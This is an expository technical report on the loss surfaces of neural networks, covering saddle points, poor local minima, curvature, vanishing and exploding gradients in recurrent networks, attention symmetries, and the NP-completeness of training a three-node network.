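# Saddle points, poor local minima and the training of deep networks

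## What a loss surface is and where gradient descent can be held up

The loss surface of a neural network is the graph of the network's error plotted against its adjustable numbers. Training the network means looking for a low point on this surface, almost always by taking many small steps downhill. Large networks have billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can survey the whole surface, and training relies on the local slope alone. Following the slope leads to the lowest point on some surfaces, but this isn't guaranteed for deep networks. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces the study of these surfaces back to the 1980s, and the worry that training would get stuck in a hollow far above the lowest point is about as old.

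### Weights, losses and update rules

A network turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple non-linear functions, layer after layer. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Many texts call the added numbers "biases", but training treats both kinds alike. Here w denotes the full list of weights. Training needs a set of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and a measure of the error on one example, such as the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs.

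The training loss L(w) is the average error on the training examples. The test loss is the same average on examples kept out of training. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the older statistical names, calling the training loss the "empirical risk" and the expected error on new data from the same source the "risk". The test loss is an estimate of the risk.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the training loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step:

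wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ)

Here k is the step number and η is the step size, or learning rate. If η is too large, the steps overshoot regions of low loss, and if it is too small, training is slow.

The full gradient requires a pass over every training example, and there may be many millions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces it with an estimate gₖ from a small random sample, or mini-batch:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηgₖ

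On average the estimate equals the true gradient, but single draws scatter around it. Larger mini-batches reduce the scatter and cost more to compute.

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

Boris Polyak introduced momentum in 1964 as the "heavy ball" method, named after a ball that keeps some of its speed as it rolls down a valley. Steps grow in directions where successive gradients have the same sign, while gradients that alternate in sign partly cancel.

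Adam, a very widely used method for training neural networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηuₖ / √(sₖ + ε)

In this formula, uₖ is a running average of past gradients and sₖ is a running average of their squares, both corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division and the square root act on each weight separately, so a weight whose gradients have been small gets a relatively larger step. On the first step, the gradient's size cancels almost completely, and every weight moves by about η. In practice, both momentum and Adam use mini-batch gradients.

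### A surface with two weights

A network with only two weights already shows most of what can happen. Let it multiply its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so that its output is abx, and let the desired output be x itself. If the inputs are scaled so that their average square is 1, half the average squared error is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)²/2

*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) derives the general form of this loss, without the factor of one half, for a chain of any number of single-weight layers. Sun and colleagues use the two-weight case as their first example too. This two-weight network has no non-linear functions, so it can represent only straight lines through the origin, but its loss surface is curved because the two weights multiply each other.

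A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Petersen and Zech cite the classical guarantee that, on a smooth convex function that has a minimum, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum. The two-weight loss is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1/2 at (0, 0), halfway between them.

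Gradient descent can come to rest only at a critical point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. The two slopes here are

∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab) and ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab)

Both partial derivatives are zero only when ab = 1 or when a and b are both zero. The condition ab = 1 describes a curve with two branches, one through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). The loss is 0 everywhere on this curve, and since a square cannot be negative, all these points are global minima, meaning that no setting of the weights gives a lower loss. A local minimum only has to be at least as low as the points near it. It is poor if its training loss is well above the lowest the network could reach. Papers also call such minima "bad", and they use "spurious" for any local minimum that is not global.

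The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is 1/2. It is a saddle point, which is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. When a and b both equal a small nonzero number t, the loss is (1 − t²)²/2, which is less than 1/2. When a = t and b = −t, the loss is (1 + t²)²/2, which is more than 1/2. The surface is therefore non-convex but has no poor local minimum, so losing the guarantee that convexity provides does not mean that gradient descent will fail.

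A small change to the network creates a poor local minimum. Sun and colleagues replace b with the non-linear function φ(b) = −(b − 1)²/8. At a = 1, b = 1 the network's output is zero, and any small change to the weights leaves it at zero or makes it negative. The desired output is positive, so no nearby point has a lower loss. The loss reaches zero only where a is negative.

The two-weight surface can illustrate mini-batch noise. Suppose the training set has two examples, both with input 1, and desired outputs of 0.8 and 1.2. The loss is then the same function as before plus a constant 0.02, so (1, 1) is still a global minimum. But at that point the gradient for each weight is +0.2 from the first example alone and −0.2 from the second alone. Full gradient descent would stay at (1, 1), but SGD with one example per step keeps jittering around the curve unless the step size shrinks over time.

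### Curvature and the Hessian

The gradient is zero at both minima and saddles. To tell them apart, one usually looks at second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. For the two-weight loss, its diagonal entries are b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. The Hessian's eigenvectors give a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The surface bends upwards along a direction if the eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative.

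| Point | Loss | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | −1 and +1 | saddle |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 2 | global minimum |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0 and 100.01 | global minimum |

At the origin, the eigenvalue −1 belongs to the direction a = b, which leads down towards the minima, and +1 belongs to the direction a = −b. At (1, 1), one eigenvalue is zero because moving along the curve ab = 1 does not change the loss. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works out the general case, which implies that the non-zero eigenvalue at a minimum (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a².

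The index of a critical point is the fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative. It is 1/2 at the origin and 0 along the curve of minima. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses this definition, while Sun and colleagues use "index" for the number of negative eigenvalues.

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, limits the step size η. Close to a minimum, along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the displacement grows and the iterates move away from the minimum. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call 2/η the stability threshold. At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2, so any step size below 1 is safe. At (10, 0.1) the step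 size has to stay below about 0.02, even though the network computes the same function at both points.

The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive curvature. Each minimum of the two-weight loss has only one positive curvature, so the ratio there is 1. The bowl (12x² + y²)/2, which Petersen and Zech use as an illustration, has condition number 12. When the ratio is large, the bowl looks like a ravine and gradient descent is slow, because a step small enough for the steep walls makes little progress along the gently sloping floor.

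### Strict saddles, degenerate saddles and plateaus

A saddle is strict if the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue there, as it does at the origin of the two-weight surface. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) considers smooth functions on which every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. It proves that gradient descent from a random starting point, with a small enough constant step, almost surely ends at a local minimum unless the function keeps falling without limit. Some starting points do lead to a saddle, but the chance of drawing one is zero. For the two-weight loss, Wendin and Altafini show that these are exactly the points on the line a = −b, in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. The 2016 theorem sets no limit on how long gradient descent can spend near a saddle on the way to a minimum.

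With a third weight, the loss becomes (1 − abc)²/2. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls when all three weights are slightly positive and rises when one of them is slightly negative. But every second derivative is zero there, so the way down appears only in the third derivatives, not in the Hessian. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves that, for linear networks in general, the origin is a strict saddle with two layers of weights and has a zero Hessian with three or more. Here, a saddle is called degenerate if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. With all weights at 0.01, each slope is about 0.01 in the two-weight network and about 0.0001 in the three-weight one.

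Much of the literature uses the word "degenerate" differently from this report. *Exploiting Negative Curvature in Deterministic and Stochastic Optimization* (2017) follows the common convention, under which a saddle is non-degenerate only if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. A saddle with eigenvalues −1, 0 and 2 is degenerate under this convention, even though it is strict and its negative eigenvalue gives a descent direction. Wendin and Altafini avoid the ambiguity by writing "non-strict".

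A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. Saddles are one possible cause. If gradient descent starts at (0.01, 0.01) on the two-weight surface with step size 0.1, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.00002. With the same step size, the first step from (0.5, 0.5) lowers it by about 0.028, more than a thousand times as much. Dauphin and colleagues point out that plateaus around saddles can give the illusion of a local minimum. A flat training curve is therefore not enough to identify what kind of point is nearby.

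### Three questions about a training run

When people say that a network "trains badly", they may mean that training stops too high, that it gets down too slowly, or that a low training loss does not carry over to new data. Two quantities help to keep these complaints apart. The optimisation gap is the training loss reached minus the lowest training loss the same network could reach. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. It follows that

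test loss = lowest reachable training loss + optimisation gap + generalisation gap

Sun and colleagues split the optimisation gap further into two parts. The first is the difference between the loss when training ends and the loss it would approach if training continued forever. The second is the difference between that eventual loss and the lowest possible one, and only this part measures the effect of getting stuck.

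On the two-weight surface, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) heads straight for the saddle, where its loss would stay at 1/2 however long it lasted. The run from (0.01, 0.01) is only slow. Its loss is still 0.4993 after ten steps, but falls to about 0.08 after fifty and below a billionth after a hundred. Someone who stopped both runs after ten steps would see nearly the same loss in each.

A network that has minimised its training loss can still make errors on new data. Suppose that the network has reached ab = 1 but that in new data the desired output is 1.2 times the input. The test loss is then 0.02, and further training on the old data will not reduce it. All points on the curve ab = 1 produce the same outputs, so the test loss is the same whichever one training has found. Larger networks can have many minima that fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for new inputs,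 so their test loss may depend on which minimum training finds.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why training is slow or stops at a high loss. The oldest is that the search gets trapped in poor local minima. The second, which Dauphin and colleagues championed in 2014, is that nearly all high-loss critical points in large networks are saddles, and that the plateaus around them cause the delay. The third is that steep directions force small steps, which make progress along shallow directions very slow, and that noise in the mini-batch gradients obscures this progress. This third explanation doesn't require any critical point.

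## Why recurrent networks and transformers have non-convex losses

The midpoint argument that ruled out convexity for the two-weight loss works for almost every neural network. It requires only a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs the same, and recurrent networks and transformers both allow many such changes.

### A proof from symmetry

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function φ and passes the result on. With one layer of m hidden units, a network computes

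f(x) = v₁φ(u₁x) + v₂φ(u₂x) + … + vₘφ(uₘx)

where uᵢ stands for a unit's incoming weights and vᵢ for its outgoing weight. Swapping the weights of the first two units only reorders the sum, so the loss stays the same. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between the original and the swapped setting would have to be at least as good as both.

At that midpoint, both units have incoming weights (u₁ + u₂)/2 and outgoing weight (v₁ + v₂)/2. They compute the same thing, so a single unit with outgoing weight v₁ + v₂ could replace them. If the loss were convex, we could therefore always remove a hidden unit without having to raise the loss. Averaging over all m! orderings of the units makes every unit identical, so convexity would also mean that one hidden unit could fit the data as well as the whole layer.

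A small example shows how convexity fails. Let φ be the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Two units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 compute the absolute value of x. They fit the training inputs 1 and −1 perfectly if the desired output is 1 for both. Swapping the units gives another perfect fit. At the midpoint between these two weight settings, both incoming weights are zero, the output is zero, and half the average squared error is 1/2. No single unit of this kind can get below 1/4, because its output can be nonzero for only one of the two inputs.

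The proof does not cover the case where one hidden unit is enough for the data, but for ReLU units a rescaling argument does. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves its contribution unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, the incoming weights are 2.5 times and the outgoing weight 0.625 times the original, so the contribution is about 1.56 times the original. A network that fitted the training data exactly at the original setting therefore no longer fits it exactly at the midpoint, provided the unit was active on at least one example.

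These symmetries create many copies of each minimum. A layer of ten different units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same loss, and rescaling turns each one into a continuous curve or surface of minima. If the original minimum is global, none of these copies is a poor local minimum. The midpoints between copies, where the wide network is equivalent to a narrower one, matter more because saddle points can arise there.

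### Using one matrix many times

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state h, from step to step:

hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + c)

Here xₜ is the new input, and the matrices W and U and the vector c are the same at every step. To compute gradients, training "unrolls" the network, treating T steps as T layers that share their weights. The symmetry proof also applies here. Swapping two state units swaps the corresponding rows and columns of W, along with the units' other weights. At the midpoint between the original and swapped weights, the two units' states stay equal if they start equal.

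Reusing W also bends the surface in a way that symmetry does not reveal. Suppose that the state is a single number that starts at 1, that each step multiplies it by w, and that it should still be 1 after T steps. The loss is

L(w) = (wᵀ − 1)²/2

where the superscript T is a power. This is the chain of single-weight layers from the previous section, with all weights forced to be equal. For T = 50 the surface looks like this:

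| w | Derivative of w⁵⁰ | Loss | Slope of the loss | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.500 | −9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.495 | −0.28 | −15.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | about 5,300 | about 6,800 | about 620,000 | about 56 million |

The curvature is the sum of two terms:

L″(w) = (50w⁴⁹)² + (w⁵⁰ − 1) · 50 · 49 · w⁴⁸

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative whenever the output is too small. At w = 0.9 the sum is 0.08 − 15.51 = −15.43, so the loss is not convex. Its curvature is negative for every w between 0 and about 0.986.

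The minimum at w = 1 has sharpness 2,500, so the step size has to stay below 2/2,500, or 0.0008. There is no poor local minimum between w = 0.5 and w = 1.1, but the result of gradient descent still depends on where in that range it starts. With a step size of 0.0005, it gets from 0.9 to the minimum in fewer than 200 steps, but from 0.5 it needs more than 200 trillion. From 1.1, the first step moves the weight to about −309.

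### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The repeated multiplication that makes w⁵⁰ so uneven also occurs with matrices. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) described the problem in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult* and gave a derivation for a single hidden unit. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) extended the derivation to networks of any width in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*.

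The error at step t depends on W through every earlier step, so its gradient is a sum with one term per step. The term for step k contains the effect of the state at k on the state at t, which the chain rule turns into a product of t − k matrices:

∂hₜ/∂hₖ = (DₜW)(Dₜ₋₁W) … (Dₖ₊₁W)

Each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of φ at that step. Let γ be the largest slope φ can have, and let s be the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Then the product can stretch a vector by a factor of at most (γs)ᵗ⁻ᵏ.

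If γs is below 1, this bound shrinks exponentially with distance in time, and the gradient from distant steps vanishes. The largest slope, γ, is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With tanh and s = 0.9, a signal that crosses 50 steps keeps at most about 0.5% of its size. Gradients can explode only if γs exceeds 1, but even then they may not, because the slopes in D may be small or successive steps may stretch the gradient in different directions. Pascanu and colleagues state this condition using W's largest eigenvalue. This is correct for networks without a non-linear function, where the product is a power of W, but their inequality for the general case requires the largest singular value, which can exceed the largest eigenvalue.

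When the gradient vanishes in this sense, the total gradient can still be large, because the terms from recent steps do not vanish. The network can therefore keep learning short-range patterns while getting almost no information about much earlier steps. Its training loss may fall steadily for a while, then level off far above the minimum, even though no critical point is nearby.

### Cliffs and gradient clipping

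In the scalar example, the second derivative explodes along with the first. Pascanu and colleagues conjectured that the two generally explode together, so that an exploding gradient marks a steep wall in the loss surface. They plotted such a wall for a one-unit network that computes xₜ = wσ(xₜ₋₁) + b, where σ is the sigmoid. The network starts from x₀ = 0.5, and its error is the squared difference between σ(x₅₀) and 0.7.

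The wall comes from the network's long-run behaviour. With w = 5 and b between about −2.66 and −2.34, the state settles at one of two resting values, depending on where it starts. From a start at 0.5, it settles at the upper value when b = −2.61, giving an error of about 0.01, but at the lower value when b = −2.62, giving an error of about 0.34. The outcome changes because the boundary between starts that lead to the upper value and starts that lead to the lower one moves past 0.5 between these two settings.

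At each end of the range of b, one resting value appears or disappears. Such a qualitative change in long-run behaviour is called a bifurcation. Kenji Doya suggested in 1993 that crossing bifurcations makes gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues replied that crossing one is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode. The jump between −2.61 and −2.62 illustrates that it isn't necessary, since the jump happens well inside the range, away from both bifurcations. It isn't sufficient because a bifurcation may create or destroy a resting value that the network's state never approaches, which has no effect on training.

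Some bifurcations do have the effect Doya suspected. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) proves that certain kinds of bifurcation in recurrent networks built from ReLU units make the gradient diverge to infinity, while others make it vanish. In its experiments, the cliffs in the loss closely followed the bifurcation curves. These results are compatible with the earlier objection, which concerns bifurcations in general.

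Gradient clipping is a simple defence against cliffs. If the length of the gradient g exceeds a chosen threshold, clipping replaces g by

g · threshold / ‖g‖

Clipping keeps the direction of the step but limits its length to the step size times the threshold. In the scalar example with a threshold of 1, the run that starts at 1.1 no longer jumps to −309. It moves by 0.0005 per step and returns to the minimum in about 200 steps. Clipping works in this example because the region beside the wall is easy to search. Pascanu and colleagues assumed the same of larger networks.

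They compared SGD with and without clipping on music and text. On the Nottingham music data, clipping lowered the training loss from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48. For predicting the next character of English text, the training loss fell from 1.46 to 1.34 bits per character and the test loss from 1.50 to 1.42. Because both losses fell, they concluded that clipping fixes an optimisation problem and does not merely prevent overfitting.

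Clipping cannot restore an error signal that has vanished. In another of their tasks, the network had to output the order of two symbols hidden in a long sequence. Neither plain nor clipped SGD could solve it for sequences longer than 20 steps. When they added a penalty that kept the error signal from shrinking as it propagated back through time, training succeeded in every run for sequences of up to 200 steps.

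### How gates and diagonal recurrences reshape the surface

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, attack vanishing gradients through their architecture. An LSTM keeps a memory that it updates by

mₜ = fₜmₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

where zₜ is new content. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step, separately for each memory unit. Along the direct path through the memory, the derivative over many steps is the product of the forget gates. If they all equal 0.99, about 60% of a signal survives 50 steps.

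Keeping signals alive has a cost. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call it the "curse of memory": the longer a network remembers, the more its state reacts to a small change in its recurrent weights, because each change acts at every remembered step. They study the recurrence hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ with λ between 0 and 1, so that no gradient can explode by repeated multiplication. For independent random inputs with variance 1, the average square of dh/dλ is

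(1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³

This equals about 264 at λ = 0.9 and about 251,000 at λ = 0.99. The same number is the curvature at the minimum if the network's task is to copy another recurrence of the same form and the loss is half the average squared difference between their states. Gradient descent then needs a step size below about 0.008 at λ = 0.9 and below about 0.000008 at λ = 0.99. The loss surface gets sharper as the memory gets longer, but it still has flat stretches away from the minimum where gradients vanish.

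Two changes to the recurrence can undo the sharpening. The first scales the inputs by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the state's size constant. The second trains a number ν in place of λ, with λ = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal changes in ν change λ less and less as λ approaches 1. Together, if training treats the scale factor as a constant, they reduce the average squared sensitivity to about 0.45 at λ = 0.9 and 0.50 at λ = 0.99. They work this well only when the inputs are independent, and some of the sensitivity remains when neighbouring inputs are similar, as in text and audio.

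Zucchet and Orvieto find rough versions of both changes in existing architectures. An LSTM computes its forget gate with a sigmoid, whose output also changes slowly near 1, and its input gate can scale down what enters the memory. Deep state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, obtain similar effects by converting a differential equation into discrete steps. Many also use a diagonal matrix for the recurrence, so each state unit has its own λ and does not feed the others directly.

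To measure what the diagonal form contributes, the two researchers trained networks to imitate small random linear recurrent networks. They compared a network with a full recurrent matrix to a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a diagonal design with both of the changes above. When the task needed long memory, the LRU did far better with about a tenth as many parameters. Most of the gain appeared when they restricted the full matrix to small blocks along its diagonal, before they added input scaling or the new parameter.

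The reason is that, with four state units, each of the steepest directions at the minimum involved only a few weights in the diagonal network but many in the full one. Adam can therefore take small steps in a few sensitive weights of a diagonal network and larger steps in the rest, whereas in a full network it has to slow down for almost every weight. The diagonal surface was no flatter, since the Hessians of the two networks had almost the same eigenvalues at the minimum.

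These experiments used linear networks and artificial data, but the pattern partly holds in more realistic settings. In untrained four-block networks given English sentences, gradients grew with memory length for a plain diagonal recurrence but stayed steady for gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of LSTMs. For LRUs, which use complex numbers, only the gradient for the angle of λ still grew. None of these designs makes the loss convex, because the loss still depends on powers of λ.

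### Attention as a product of weights

A transformer carries no state from step to step. It represents each element of the sequence, called a token, as a list of numbers, and lets every token draw information directly from others. This operation is attention. Stack the tokens' lists as the rows of a matrix X. One attention head then computes

A = softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ/√d + M), output = AXVO

The weight matrices Q and K turn each token into a query and a key, both vectors of length d. A token's score for another token is the dot product of its query with the other's key, divided by √d. The mask M sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that a network learning to predict the next token cannot use them. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives non-negative attention weights that add up to 1. The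 matrices V and O determine what information passes along. A transformer layer usually runs several heads in parallel, adds up their outputs and passes the result through a feed-forward network with one hidden layer.

The loss depends on Q and K only through their product QKᵀ. If we replace them with single numbers q and k and hold all other weights fixed, the loss has the form F(qk). Its derivatives with respect to q and k are kF′(qk) and qF′(qk), which are both zero when q = k = 0. The Hessian there has eigenvalues F′(0) and −F′(0), so the origin is a strict saddle whenever F′(0) is not zero. Choosing F(z) = (1 − z)²/2 recovers the two-weight loss. For full matrices, the gradient with respect to Q is also zero when K is zero, and vice versa. V and O form a second product of the same kind.

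Changing the signs of both Q and K leaves QKᵀ, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The midpoint between the two settings is Q = K = 0, where all scores are zero and every token attends equally to all the tokens it may see. A convex loss would be no higher at this midpoint than at the two settings, so a transformer's loss is non-convex if any learned attention pattern does better than equal attention.

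The sign change is one of many such symmetries. For any invertible matrix R, replacing Q by QR and K by K(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. With d = 64, the loss is therefore constant along 4,096 independent directions per head. Swapping two heads also leaves the loss unchanged. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, add that the same is true of splitting a head into two equivalent heads and adjusting their output weights to compensate.

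The usual training loss for transformers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, the scores that a final softmax turns into these probabilities, but not in the weights, because the logits depend on the weights non-linearly. Huan and Yuan write the curvature of the loss as a sum of two terms, as in the recurrent example. One comes from the convex cross-entropy and is never negative. The other is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the curvature of the logits, and it can have either sign.

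Softmax also produces nearly flat regions. If a token can attend to two others and their scores differ by g, the larger attention weight is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its slope with respect to g is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at g = 0, about 0.007 at g = 5 and about 0.00005 at g = 10, where the softmax is saturated. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets only a tiny gradient towards the right one. Dividing the scores by √d helps keep them moderate at the start of training.

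Saturation at the network's final softmax is less harmful. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct answer, so a confident mistake still gives a large gradient. However, Huan and Yuan show that the curvature tends to zero as one logit grows much larger than the others.

### A small transformer with poor local minima

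Symmetries produce saddles and copies of good minima, but we cannot tell from them whether a transformer's loss also has poor local minima. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues answer this question for a very simple case in *Local to Global* (2024). Their data are sequences of zeros and ones from a first-order Markov chain, which means that each symbol depends only on the one before. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability p, and after a 1, it is 0 with probability q.

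They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on such sequences. It used the same vector to represent the input symbol and to read out the prediction, a common economy called weight tying. After training, its weight matrices had an almost one-dimensional structure, and the attention term contributed almost nothing, as one would expect when only the current symbol matters. This let them reduce the network to three numbers: e for the embedding, w for the feed-forward part and b for the bias. If the current symbol is x, the logit for a 1 coming next is

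e²Cx + b − e²/2, with C = 1 + 2w|w|

They found every critical point of the average loss on such data for all p and q between 0 and 1, except when p + q = 1. The last column gives the loss for p = q = 0.9, where the sequence mostly alternates between 0 and 1.

| Kind of point | Condition on e and w | Value of b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | e²C = log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)] | e²/2 + log[p/(1 − p)] | 0.325 |
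| Poor local minimum | e = 0 and (p + q − 1)C > 0 | log(p/q) | 0.693 |
| Saddle point | e = 0 and (p + q − 1)C ≤ 0 | log(p/q) | 0.693 |

At a global minimum, the network predicts the next symbol with the correct probabilities. At the poor minima, e is zero, so the network ignores the current symbol and always predicts a 1 with a probability equal to the overall frequency of 1s. For the alternating sequence, it gives each symbol a probability of one half.

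The trap comes from the square on e. If p + q is greater than 1, a 1 makes another 1 less likely, so e²C must be negative. Because e² cannot be negative, C must be, which requires w to be below about −0.71. If w is above this value, moving e away from zero in either direction pushes the predictions the wrong way and raises the loss. If the input and output used separate numbers a and e, the product ae could take either sign, and the same reduced formula would have a saddle at a = e = 0. This trap therefore depends on weight tying, and attention does not contribute to it.

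When e = 0 and b is at its best value, w has no effect on the loss, so these minima are not isolated. One can lower w without changing the loss, and once w passes below −0.71, the poor minima become saddle points. Gradient descent does not change w here, because the derivative of the loss with respect to w is proportional to e², which is zero.

Where training ends depends on the starting weights. Makkuva and colleagues analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeping b at its best value throughout. If e and w start as small random numbers, the run almost certainly ends at a poor local minimum when p + q is greater than 1, and at a global minimum when it is less than 1. They then tested the full one-layer transformer with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. From the usual small random weights, its loss levelled off at about 0.67, the value for predicting overall frequencies. From weights chosen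 in the region that leads to a global minimum, it reached the lowest possible loss, which for these probabilities is only slightly lower, at about 0.62. They left deeper networks and more complex sequences to later work.

Huan and Yuan construct a still simpler example by hand. They freeze all the weights of a one-layer transformer except a bias vector, which has to follow a chosen curve as a single number a varies. There is one training example and there are two possible answers. The correct answer's logit exceeds the other by

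S − κ(a² − 1)² − τa

where S is large and τ is much smaller than κ. With S = 5, κ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.006 near a = −1 and 0.007 near a = 1, with a hump of 0.018 between them. Reversing the sign of τ makes the well near a = 1 the better one. Since the input is the same in both cases, no rule that chooses the starting point from the inputs alone can always pick the better well.

That conclusion about starting rules holds for the restricted problem, but the two wells are weak evidence about ordinary transformers. The logits depend linearly on the bias vector, so the loss is convex if training can change the bias freely. The hump between the wells exists only because the bias is restricted to a curve that doubles back on itself.

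### Non-convexity does not settle how hard training is

All these networks have non-convex losses, but they train very differently. The higher loss between two copies of a good network doesn't hinder training, because a run has to find only one of them. Training the 50-step recurrence can be extremely slow even with no poor local minimum in the way. The Markov-chain transformer does have poor local minima, but they trap only some runs. Explaining a difficult training run requires knowing which critical points lie near its path and how steep the loss surface is along it.

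## The view that poor local minima are the obstacle

The oldest explanation of why training fails is that gradient descent gets trapped in poor local minima, and strong results support it. Such minima provably exist for almost any realistic training set, gradient descent reaches some of them from ordinary random starts, and widening a network does not always remove them.

### From the 1980s to layer-by-layer pretraining

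Backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's gradient layer by layer, became popular in the mid-1980s. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that its advocates wrote "as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem". They pictured training as a climb, so their local maxima correspond to local minima of the loss. According to Sun and colleagues, Minsky and Papert also conjectured that training would become increasingly intractable as the number of inputs grew.

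Much of the early argument concerned XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, describe conflicting results. Early analyses of the smallest network that can compute XOR found a single minimum, while a later one found poor local minima in a network with two hidden layers. The papers often defined the loss differently, so their surfaces may not be comparable. Mehta and colleagues then searched their own version of the surface nearly exhaustively, using software that chemists use to map the energies of molecules. They found poor minima even for XOR. The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell when they penalised large weights more heavily.

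Fear of local minima helped motivate layer-by-layer pretraining in the 2000s. Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed in 2006 that a deep network could learn one layer at a time, with each layer modelling the outputs of the one below without any labels. A second stage then adjusted all the layers together, usually by backpropagation in later work. A common explanation for the method's success was that pretraining placed the weights near a good local minimum. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported in the same year that large random starting weights led to poor local minima, while small ones gave tiny gradients in the early layers. Pretraining helped with both problems, so its success does not show which of them had made deep networks hard to train.

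### Training a three-node network is NP-complete

Separately, researchers asked whether any algorithm could train networks reliably. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The task is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network reproduce a given list of examples.

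A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be converted into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Blum and Rivest's proof converts a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Given a set and a list of its subsets, set splitting is the problem of deciding whether the set can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains all of any listed subset.

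Take the set {1, 2, 3} with the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The conversion creates these training examples:

| Source | Input | Desired output |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 000 | + |
| Elements 1, 2 and 3 | 100, 010, 001 | − |
| Subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 110, 011 | + |

Each hidden node cuts the space of inputs with a plane. Suppose the output node returns + only when both hidden nodes do. Together, the two planes must then cut off every − point from the origin without cutting off any + point. Splitting the set into {2} and {1, 3} gives two such planes, one that cuts off 010 and another that cuts off 100 and 001.

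Conversely, any two suitable planes give a valid split. Each element goes in the part belonging to a plane that cuts off its point. If all the elements of a listed subset went in the same part, one plane would cut off all their points. It would then also cut off the sum of those points, because the origin lies on its other side. But that sum is the subset's + point, which neither plane may cut off. Six further examples, in three extra input dimensions, rule out the other ways the output node could combine the hidden nodes.

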